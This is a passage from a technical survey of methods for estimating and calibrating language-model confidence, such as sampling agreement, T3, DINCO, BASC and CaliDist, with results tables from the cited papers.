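| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 (stated phrase) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 (stated phrase) |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 (P(True), eight examples) |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 (token probabilities) |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.204 | 0.222 | 0.211 | 0.389 (token probabilities) |
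| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.241 | 0.235 | 0.474 (token probabilities) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 (token probabilities) |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.384 (token probabilities) |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.514 (token probabilities) |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 (token probabilities) |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned with RLHF | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 (token probabilities) |

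All three scores beat the alternatives on every model, but some alternatives were very weak. A constant confidence of 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25. Token probabilities did worse than that on all eight open models, and so did stated confidence on GPT-3.5-turbo. The three sampling scores were also worse than 0.25 on the last Olmo model. P(True) was a stronger alternative, but Lyu and colleagues tested it only on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

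Instruction tuning worsened the agreement score's results for both Mistral and Olmo, and RLHF worsened them further for Olmo. Larger LLaMA models did better. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that scale improves calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy, which probably rose with size. Asking the larger models for a reasoning chain before the answer also improved the Brier score.

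### Do the variants differ in more than level?

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, tested two more variants alongside agreement, which they call cluster size. If $n_1$ samples give the chosen answer and $n_j$ samples give answer $j$, the new scores are

$$\text{Cluster number} = 1 - \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{Pairwise comparison} = \prod_{j \neq 1} \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_j}$$

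For the 6–3–1 split, the cluster-number score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 and the pairwise-comparison score is 6/9 × 6/7 ≈ 0.57. Wang and colleagues drew 16 samples per question on GSM8K, where the model writes a number, and on MathQA, which is multiple choice. The table shows ECE for the Mistral family.

| Test set | Score | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | Mixtral-8×7B | Mixtral-8×7B, instruction-tuned |
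|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | P(True) | 0.127 | 0.406 | 0.070 | 0.195 |
| | Cluster number | 0.092 | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.075 |
| | Cluster size (agreement) | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.085 |
| | Pairwise comparison | 0.248 | 0.253 | 0.238 | 0.110 |
| MathQA | P(True) | 0.350 | 0.271 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| | Cluster number | 0.331 | 0.374 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
| | Cluster size (agreement) | 0.091 | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
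| | Pairwise comparison | 0.052 | 0.065 | 0.143 | 0.054 |

Cluster number does well on GSM8K and badly on MathQA. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor MathQA result to its multiple-choice format, which limits how many different answers a model can give. With five options and 16 samples, for example, the score cannot fall below 0.69 even when the model is guessing.

The rest of the pattern seems to come from how high each variant's scores are. Pairwise comparison can never give a higher score than agreement, and cluster number usually does. On GSM8K, variants with higher scores had lower ECE, which would happen if agreement scores were too low there. On MathQA, the order was reversed for the two 7B models, which would happen if agreement scores were too high. By Brier score, agreement was the best of the three or within 0.008 of the best in all eight settings, so it is the safest choice.

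*Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computed all of these scores from the same samples, and its results fit this explanation. Qwen-turbo's agreement scores were too high on GSM8K. Replacing them with the distance between the top two answers, which is never higher than agreement, lowered ECE from 0.154 to 0.127. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the same change raised ECE from 0.081 to 0.170.

The GPT-3.5-turbo result also conflicts with Lyu and colleagues' advice to use distance or entropy for models trained with RLHF. On GSM8K, the entropy score had an ECE of 0.291 for this model, the worst of the five. They warn that their advice rests partly on a single pair of models. Without labels, a user cannot reliably tell which variant has the right level.

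### Estimation error and model error

Zhou and colleagues split the error of an agreement score into two parts. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, $\hat p$ the share of $n$ samples that give it, and $z$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p - z)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(p - z)^2}_{\text{model error}}$$

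Estimation error arises because a finite sample only approximates $p$. Model error is the squared gap between $p$ itself and the outcome. More samples reduce only the estimation error.

If $p$ is 0.6 and the answer is right, the model error is 0.16. The estimation error is 0.24 with one sample, 0.048 with five, 0.024 with ten and 0.006 with forty. The first few samples therefore remove most of the estimation error. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, where three to five samples already improved the Brier score a lot and it usually stopped improving after 15 to 20.

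Model error differs from miscalibration. In the earlier ten-answer example, the constant score of 0.6 was perfectly calibrated but had an average squared error of 0.24. The formula also assumes that the answer is fixed in advance, so it leaves out the upward bias from choosing the most common one.

Agreement scores can be badly calibrated even with many samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 computer science students had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. With 50 samples per question, the estimation error was at most 0.005. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.89, but its majority answers were right only 48% of the time. Its ECE was 0.41 because it often repeated the same wrong answer. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, had an average agreement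 of 0.79, an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 0.22.

Reducing model error requires changing what the model writes. In Huang and colleagues' method, the model generates answers one at a time. When a new answer differs from the majority so far, the model compares the two solutions and adds a warning to a checklist, which goes into the next prompt. Using about as many calls as 20 ordinary samples, the method lowered the ECE of agreement from 0.081 to 0.039 for GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, and from 0.154 to 0.102 for Qwen-turbo. The calls have to run in sequence, so the method is slower than drawing samples in parallel.

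### Can token probabilities replace some of the samples?

Counting estimates a probability that the model has partly revealed already. When a model writes a reasoning chain, its token probabilities give the exact probability of that chain. Zhou and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of the distinct chains that end in the same answer, a method they call perplexity consistency:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\text{distinct sampled chains } t \text{ ending in } y} p(t \mid x)$$

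Suppose only three chains lead to "Canberra", each with a probability of 0.2. Once all three have appeared in the samples, their probabilities sum to exactly 0.6 and the estimation error is zero. An estimate based on counting answers would keep fluctuating around 0.6.

In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, if $k$ equally likely chains lead to an answer with total probability $p$, the share of that probability still missing after $n$ samples is on average $(1 - p/k)^n$. This share shrinks exponentially, whereas the estimation error from counting shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. When $p = 0.6$, ten samples leave 11% of the probability missing if there are three chains, but 99% if there are 1,000. Long solutions can be worded in a vast number of ways, so the exponential rate offers little practical benefit for them.

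Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage disappears when probabilities are very small, and they add a pruning step. The step fits a mixture of two distributions to the chain probabilities, one for high values and one for low, and drops the chains that probably belong to the low group. It always keeps chains with above-average probability.

In tests on four sets of mathematics problems with InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the full method matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with 50% to 71% fewer samples. Calibration improved much less, with average ECE falling from 0.134 to 0.124. Most of that improvement came from two of the four datasets, and on a third, AIME, ECE barely changed.

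The experiments also seem to differ from the theory. On OlympiadBench, choosing the single most probable chain gave 7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.87, which implies an average confidence of about 94%. The product of hundreds of token probabilities would be far lower, so the experiments probably used length-normalised probabilities. If nearly all of these are close to 1, adding them up is much like counting votes, which may be why calibration improved so little.

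### What sampling costs

Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and reasoning models use a lot of compute for each sample. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measured how much extra samples improve the confidence score, testing three open reasoning models on 17 tasks with up to 60,000 tokens per sample. It also tested a combined score, which averages agreement with the mean stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer. The table shows AUROC.

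| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

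Agreement between two samples is a weak confidence score because it can only be 0.5 or 1, so many right and wrong answers tie. The model's stated confidence breaks many of these ties. Combining the two scores worked better with two samples than either score alone did with eight, so it is worth asking for a stated confidence when already drawing a second sample.

Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

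Weighting the votes can also reduce the number of samples needed. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each sample's vote by the model's confidence in that sample. With P(True) as the weight, ten samples matched the accuracy of 18.6 samples with ordinary voting, averaged over nine models and four datasets. Computing P(True) added only about 20 input tokens and one output token per sample. However, the method needs labelled questions to tune how strongly confidence affects the vote, and the saving was measured by the accuracy of the chosen answer, not the calibration of its score.

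The best-calibrated confidence score helped this weighted vote least. When the model rated each answer 0 or 1, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.005, but the saving was only 10%. P(True) had an ECE of 0.030 and a saving of 46%. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain that a score can be calibrated by separating easy questions from hard ones, but voting requires a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, P(True) favoured the right one 62.3% of the time, and the 0-or-1 rating did so only 52.2% of the time.

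### Predicting agreement from two responses

A user who needs confidence scores for many questions can do the extra sampling in advance. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) introduces BASC, which samples two responses to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions, then learns to predict agreement from a single response.

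Two responses to a single question say little about agreement, because they either match or differ. But the probability that the second matches the first equals the agreement score that the first answer would get from unlimited sampling, so averaging the matches over many similar questions gives an unbiased estimate of their average agreement. For example, if the first responses to 100 questions each have a mean token probability of about 0.9, and the second response matches the first in 70 cases, BASC would assign a confidence of about 0.7 to new responses with a mean token probability of 0.9. It uses isotonic regression to fit the whole curve from mean token probability to agreement.

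One version of BASC uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities as its starting score. Another first trains a small logistic regression to predict agreement, not correctness, from the reasoning model's activations at the last token. Both are label-free, but neither is strictly training-free, because each fits a calibrator to a set of questions before use. The first version involves less training because it only rescales an existing score, as temperature scaling does.

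Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families. They used two mathematics datasets and three question-answering datasets. For each dataset, they used 400 questions for calibration and 600 for testing. The table averages results over the 36 combinations of model and dataset they ran.

| Score | Responses per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
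|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC, token probabilities | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC, learned score | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Calibrator trained on labels | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

BASC cuts the ECE of token probabilities by about two thirds. It needs 800 responses in advance, which is fewer than the 810 needed to draw nine extra samples for each of 90 new questions. A version that processes the response text with a separate model, instead of using the reasoning model's activations, did about as well, so the method can also work with closed models.

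BASC has a lower ECE than agreement among 100 samples, the quantity it learns to predict. This is probably because it gives similar scores to many different answers, so cases where agreement is too high and cases where it is too low partly cancel out. But BASC is worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.647 or 0.685, compared with 0.836 for agreement among 100 samples. Sampling each new question therefore still helps a lot in finding wrong answers.

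Zollo and colleagues prove that the gap between BASC's confidence and the true agreement goes to zero as the number of calibration questions grows. The guarantee is loose with only a few hundred questions. It also covers only agreement, so if a model keeps repeating a wrong answer, BASC will learn to give that answer high confidence.

The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. When Zollo and colleagues calibrated on one mathematics dataset and tested on the other, the token-probability version had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for uncorrected token probabilities. The version with a learned score did better, at 0.095.

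## Does arguing for every possible answer reduce overconfidence?

A model may be overconfident in an answer because it has not considered the alternatives. Three methods make it consider them. T3 has the model argue for every option before it states its confidence, DINCO has it rate each alternative separately, and CaliDist suggests wrong answers to see whether the model changes its answer. On GPT-3.5, T3 was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than a single request for confidence. However, averaging the model's confidence over several versions of that request gave most of the same gain, and T3 did less well on other models.

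### Do models trust their own answers too much?

*Think Twice Before Trusting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that language models are biased towards answers they have generated. Agreement scores and P(True) are based only on those answers, so the bias also affects the confidence score.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, later tested for this bias directly. They gave six open models four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They proposed the options one at a time and asked how confident the model was that each was correct. In one version the option appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation, and in the other in the user's turn. Every model was more confident when the answer seemed to be its own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18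 for confidence stated as a percentage and 27 for confidence stated as a phrase. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for percentages from Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for phrases from Qwen3 30B.

This suggests a simple remedy: move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking about it. This lowered ECE by an average of 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. But three quarters of the options in this test were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in all options will lower ECE. For percentages and phrases, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as mean confidence. The remedy therefore seems to correct the overall level of the scores, but it is unclear from these figures whether it also helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

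Another response to doubtful answers is to revise them. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) told models to keep an answer if they were very confident and otherwise to update it. This raised GPT-4's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 85.1% to 86.6%, but the method does not produce a confidence score.

Before building T3, Li and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether considering other answers could help. They used questions that people had edited slightly to change the correct answer, such as a film review rewritten to reverse its verdict. If a model calls both versions positive, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Suppose it is 90% confident that the original is positive and 80% confident that the edited version is positive too. The second judgement implies only 20% confidence that the original is positive, so the average is 55%. If the model had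 called the edited version negative with 80% confidence, the average would have been 85%. This adjustment improved AUROC on GPT-3.5, mainly by lowering the scores of wrong answers. But it needs a hand-edited copy of every question, which T3 replaces with arguments written by the model.

### How T3 works

T3 needs a question with a list of candidate answers. The model first answers the question as usual, and T3 then estimates the confidence in that answer in two steps:

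1. The model receives each candidate in a separate prompt and writes a justification for it as the correct answer.
2. A new prompt presents the question with all the justifications and asks for several guesses with a probability for each, as in Tian and colleagues' multi-guess prompt. The model does this twice, with the justifications in the original order and then in reverse.

The confidence score for an answer $a$ to a question $q$ with $N$ candidates is the average of the two probabilities:

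$$c(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,p(a \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_N) + p(a \mid q, e_N, \dots, e_1)\,\bigr]$$

Here $e_i$ is the justification for candidate $i$, and $p$ is the probability that the model generates as text. The method takes $N + 2$ model calls in addition to the one that produces the original answer.

One test question is how to repair a torn shirt. Option (a) is to thread a needle, pull the torn fabric together and sew. Option (b) is the same, except you turn the shirt inside out first. The correct answer is (b), but GPT-3.5 chose (a) with a confidence of 0.7 under the ordinary multi-guess prompt.

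In step 1, GPT-3.5's argument for (a) was that it is clear and has no unnecessary steps. Its argument for (b) was that turning the shirt inside out hides the stitches. In step 2, it gave (a) 0.6 and (b) 0.4 when the argument for (a) came first, and (a) 0.3 and (b) 0.7 when the argument for (b) came first. T3's score for (a) is the average, (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45, which correctly indicates that the answer is doubtful.

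The order of the arguments had a large effect here, with the model preferring whichever option was justified first. The same thing happened in Li and colleagues' other example, about removing dog hair from a couch, where the score fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Reversing the order therefore cancels out a bias and can also show whether one argument is much stronger. If the arguments are about equally convincing, the order decides the answer and the average ends up near 0.5. If one is much stronger, it should win in both positions and the score should stay high.

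### Results on three models

Li and colleagues tested T3 on 300 questions from each of six datasets. IMDB and Flipkart contain film and product reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative. SNLI and HANS contain pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether one follows from the other. CommonsenseQA contains general-knowledge questions with five options. In PIQA, the model chooses the better of two ways to do an everyday task.

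The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. The prompt ensemble, CAPE, asks the model the multi-guess question in five formats and averages the answers, without any justifications. "Agreement" means agreement among 30 sampled reasoning chains.

| Test set | Agreement: AUROC | Multi-guess prompt: AUROC | Prompt ensemble: AUROC | T3: AUROC | Prompt ensemble: ECE | T3: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
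| IMDB | 0.756 | 0.828 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| Flipkart | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.764 | 0.813 | 0.107 | 0.015 |
| SNLI | 0.667 | 0.636 | 0.690 | 0.779 | 0.030 | 0.157 |
| HANS | 0.594 | 0.533 | 0.719 | 0.699 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.818 | 0.694 | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.879 | 0.834 | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.058 | 0.044 |

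T3 had the highest AUROC on four of the six datasets and lost to the prompt ensemble on HANS and PIQA. Its average AUROC was 0.098 higher than that of the multi-guess prompt it builds on. The ensemble improved on the same prompt by 0.077 using five calls, while T3 uses four to seven. Most of T3's lead over the ensemble comes from SNLI. Without that dataset, T3 averages 0.812 and the ensemble 0.805.

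The small test sets make some of these comparisons, and the lowest ECE figures, uncertain. GPT-3.5 got 95% of the IMDB questions right, so the AUROC there depends on the ranking of about 15 wrong answers. At 71% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated score would typically have an ECE of about 0.02 or more on 300 questions by chance. T3's 0.009 on CommonsenseQA therefore partly reflects luck or the way the answers fell into bins.

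T3's ECE of 0.157 on SNLI was much worse than the ensemble's, although T3 ranked the answers better. Its scores were probably too low. Li and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.25 for SNLI and 0.5 for every other dataset in a separate test that accepts or rejects answers by their score. Arguing for all three options may have led the model to spread its probability too widely. Combining T3 with the ordinary multi-guess score reduced ECE on SNLI to 0.024 and barely changed AUROC.

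T3 did less well on the other two models, each tested on three datasets. With Zhipu AI's GLM-4, it was slightly ahead of the ensemble on Flipkart and slightly behind on HANS. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.723 for the plain multi-guess prompt, so the arguments added almost nothing. Agreement over reasoning chains reached 0.831. Combining T3 with the multi-guess score raised its AUROC to 0.810, still below agreement.

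With Gemini 1.0 Pro, T3 on its own was not the best method on any of the three datasets. Li and colleagues found that Gemini often generated its own answer and explained that instead of defending the assigned option as instructed, which leaves the second step without arguments for the alternatives.

### Which part of T3 does the work?

Li and colleagues changed one part of T3 at a time and measured AUROC on GPT-3.5.

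| Version | IMDB | Flipkart | SNLI | HANS | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full T3 | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.779 | 0.699 | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.807 |
| Ordinary reasoning chains instead of justifications | 0.724 | 0.766 | 0.671 | 0.537 | 0.787 | 0.813 | 0.716 |
| One justification per prompt, scores averaged | 0.865 | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.541 | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| One order only | 0.759 | 0.717 | 0.706 | 0.607 | 0.833 | 0.804 | 0.738 |

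Replacing the justifications with the same number of ordinary reasoning chains caused the largest average drop, lowering the average AUROC to 0.716. The multi-guess prompt without any added text scored 0.709, so giving the model more reasoning to read is not enough by itself. Ordinary chains are likely to support the answer the model already prefers, so several of them mostly repeat arguments for that answer. Fu (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found a related effect in token probabilities. Models that reasoned before choosing an option became more confident in their choice, especially when it was wrong.

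Using only one order removed about two thirds of T3's advantage over the multi-guess prompt. AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.759 on IMDB but only from 0.835 to 0.833 on CommonsenseQA. Averaging over both orders also produces more distinct scores and so fewer ties, which may account for some of the difference.

Showing the arguments together in one prompt mattered most on SNLI and HANS. When each prompt contained only one justification, AUROC on HANS fell to 0.541, close to chance. On PIQA, separate prompts worked slightly better.

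The wording of the instructions also matters. Li and colleagues tried three rewordings of the prompt that asks for justifications. The average AUROC was 0.842 on PIQA, 0.780 on Flipkart and 0.627 on HANS. The HANS figure is well below the 0.699 in the main results, so T3's advantage over simpler methods on that dataset depends partly on favourable wording.

### Having the model write its own alternatives

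Many questions do not come with a list of options. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) has the model generate plausible alternatives to its own answer. In this method, called DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), the model rates its confidence in each alternative separately. If the model is also confident in several answers that cannot all be true, DINCO lowers the model's confidence in the original answer.

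Asking about each answer separately exposes overconfidence. When a model rates several answers in one response, as in T3, it can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up to 1, but separate ratings often add up to far more. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 30B's stated percentages for the four options had an ECE of 0.676. Only one option in four is correct, so if the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy at every confidence level, it gave each option about 93% confidence on average.

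Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility, where a model becomes more willing to accept a claim because it is in the prompt. They expect the effect to be strongest on topics the model knows little about. In line with this, Qwen3-8B's total confidence over ten candidate answers tended to be higher on TriviaQA questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

If suggestibility inflates the confidence in all the competing answers by about the same factor, dividing by the total cancels it out. For an original answer $c_0$ and a set $C$ of alternatives, the normalised confidence is

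$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model's confidence in a single answer, from P(True) or a stated percentage. The weight $w_{\text{unique}}$ is low for an alternative that repeats another one, and $w_{\text{contra}}$ is low for an alternative that does not contradict the original answer. Because $\beta$ is at least 1, normalising can lower a confidence score but never raise it. DINCO's final score is the average of the normalised confidence and the agreement score.

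In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked what a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case, and it answered "A gun" with a P(True) of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb, 1.00 to a stash of drugs and 0.92 to a set of keys. "A jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" each counted about half, because they are nearly the same answer. "A secret weapon" counted very little, because a gun is a secret weapon too. The weighted total was 5.91, so the normalised confidence was 1.00 / 5.91 = 0.17. The reference answer is "a machine gun", so the model's answer was at least nearly right, but its other ratings suggest that it was guessing.

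In a second example, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years a man served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered 2 with 100% confidence, but the correct answer is 3. When asked about the other numbers from 1 to 10, it gave seven of them 100% confidence and two of them 80%. Normalising across all ten answers reduced its confidence in 2 from 100% to 10%.

The table compares DINCO with P(True), sequence probability and agreement among ten samples. The GPT and Gemini models answered questions from SimpleQA, which are short, factual and designed to be hard for leading models. The other models answered questions from TriviaQA.

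| Model | P(True): ECE | Sequence probability: ECE | Agreement: ECE | DINCO: ECE | P(True): AUROC | Sequence probability: AUROC | Agreement: AUROC | DINCO: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.863 |
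| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.243 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.764 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.303 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.790 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.263 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.098 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

DINCO had the lowest ECE of the four for every model except Qwen3-1.7B. It also had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA, although its lead over P(True) for Qwen3-32B was only 0.001. On SimpleQA, sequence probability ranked the answers slightly better than DINCO and needed no extra calls.

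DINCO used five samples and five alternatives, which took 32% more computation than ten ordinary samples. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, even agreement among 100 samples was less well calibrated than DINCO.

The method was much weaker for GPT-4.1 when it could use only text, with the model listing the alternatives itself and stating its confidence as a percentage. AUROC fell to 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement, although ECE was still lower (0.161 compared with 0.220). The Tunisia example suggests why AUROC was low. If a model gives nearly every number full confidence, its normalised confidence will be about 0.1 whichever number it chose, so the score depends more on how many alternatives it lists than on whether it is right.

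DINCO also relies on a second, small language model to judge which answers repeat or contradict one another, much as semantic entropy does. Without it, DINCO's ECE for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.097 to 0.130 and its AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.810.

### Does the answer survive a distraction?

DINCO asks about alternatives without recommending any of them. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) tries to change the model's answer by repeating the question with misleading text that points to each option the model did not choose. The text can be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is..."), a question ("Do you think the answer could be...?"), or part of the material the model has to judge. For assertions and questions, the prompt also tells the model to rely on its own reasoning.

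CaliDist measures two kinds of instability. Suppose the model first gives the answer $\hat y$ with confidence $p$, and then gives the answers $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_k$ with confidences $p'_1, \dots, p'_k$ to the $k$ distracting prompts. Then

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_j \neq \hat y]\, p'_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p'_j\,\Bigr|, \qquad \lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

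The first quantity, $\mu$, is high when the model often switches to another answer with high confidence. The second, $\delta$, is the change in average confidence. The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. After rescaling $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ to a value $\lambda$ between 0 and 10, CaliDist multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{p}{1 + e^{-\beta(\lambda - \alpha)}}$$

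Jawad and Caragea illustrate this with a model that mostly keeps its answer but whose confidence in it drops sharply. The confidence starts at 0.9 and averages 0.4 under distraction, and $\mu$ is 0.1. So $\delta$ is 0.5 and, without the rescaling, $\lambda$ is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the factor is 0.45 and the final confidence is 0.41.

The method fits parameters to labelled data, although Jawad and Caragea describe it as requiring no training. For each model, dataset and type of distraction, they choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the Brier score on 200 questions with known answers. They also use these questions to set the range for rescaling $\lambda$. The model's weights stay unchanged, but the method comes close to training a separate predictor of correctness, because the curve is a logistic regression that predicts correctness from $\lambda$.

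The table gives the average ECE before and after applying CaliDist. The test sets mostly involve classification or multiple choice, and the number of test sets varies between rows.

| Model | Starting score | Datasets | Before | Assertion | Question | Altered material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Token probability | 7 | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-8B | Token probability | 7 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
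| GPT-4o mini | Token probability | 3 | 0.206 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Token probability | 3 | 0.175 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated confidence | 5 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stated confidence | 5 | 0.148 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o mini | Stated confidence | 3 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stated confidence | 3 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.123 |

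The large reductions for token probabilities come partly from the labels. Qwen3-8B's uncorrected probabilities were nearly always close to 1, so its Brier score on each dataset was about equal to its error rate. Anyone with labelled questions could estimate the model's accuracy and use it as the confidence for every answer. With the correct accuracy for each dataset, this would give an average Brier score of about 0.185. CaliDist with assertions scored 0.176, only slightly better.

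The distractions do carry some information about correctness. On four datasets, CaliDist with assertions raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 over token probabilities. On CommonsenseQA, it rose from 0.700 to 0.776, whereas agreement among 15 samples scored only 0.505, which means it barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

With stated confidence, CaliDist made little difference for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The formula may be part of the reason. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.9 and switches its answer under every distraction, each time with a confidence of 0.9. Then $\mu$ is 0.9 and $\delta$ is zero, so with $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ is about a billion. An answer that never changes but whose average confidence shifts by 0.01 gets a value of about 100, so it counts as far less reliable. Exact ties in confidence should be rare with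 token probabilities but are likely with stated confidence, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers.

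## Why do these methods use only the model's own signals?

None of the methods so far checks an answer against a search engine, a database or an expert, partly because such checks and labelled answers are often unavailable. The model's own signals should also be informative in theory, because training a model to predict text rewards calibrated token probabilities, and under some conditions this calibration should extend to the meaning of whole answers. Post-training weakens this calibration, and two recent methods try to recover it using the model from before post-training.

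### Practical reasons

With enough labelled questions, one can measure how often a model is right and correct its confidence scores, but a new task often has few of them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing reliable answers for mathematics or medical diagnosis takes time and expertise, and that temperature scaling works poorly with few labels. Unlabelled questions accumulate whenever people use the model.

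Labels from another task are a poor substitute for labels from the target task. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for Llama-3.1-8B on one question-answering dataset and applied it to others. ECE was on average 0.089 higher than when they fitted and tested on the same dataset, because the model's accuracy varies widely between datasets.

Closed models limit the options further, because users cannot change the weights and often cannot see token probabilities, though they can always see the text of the answer.

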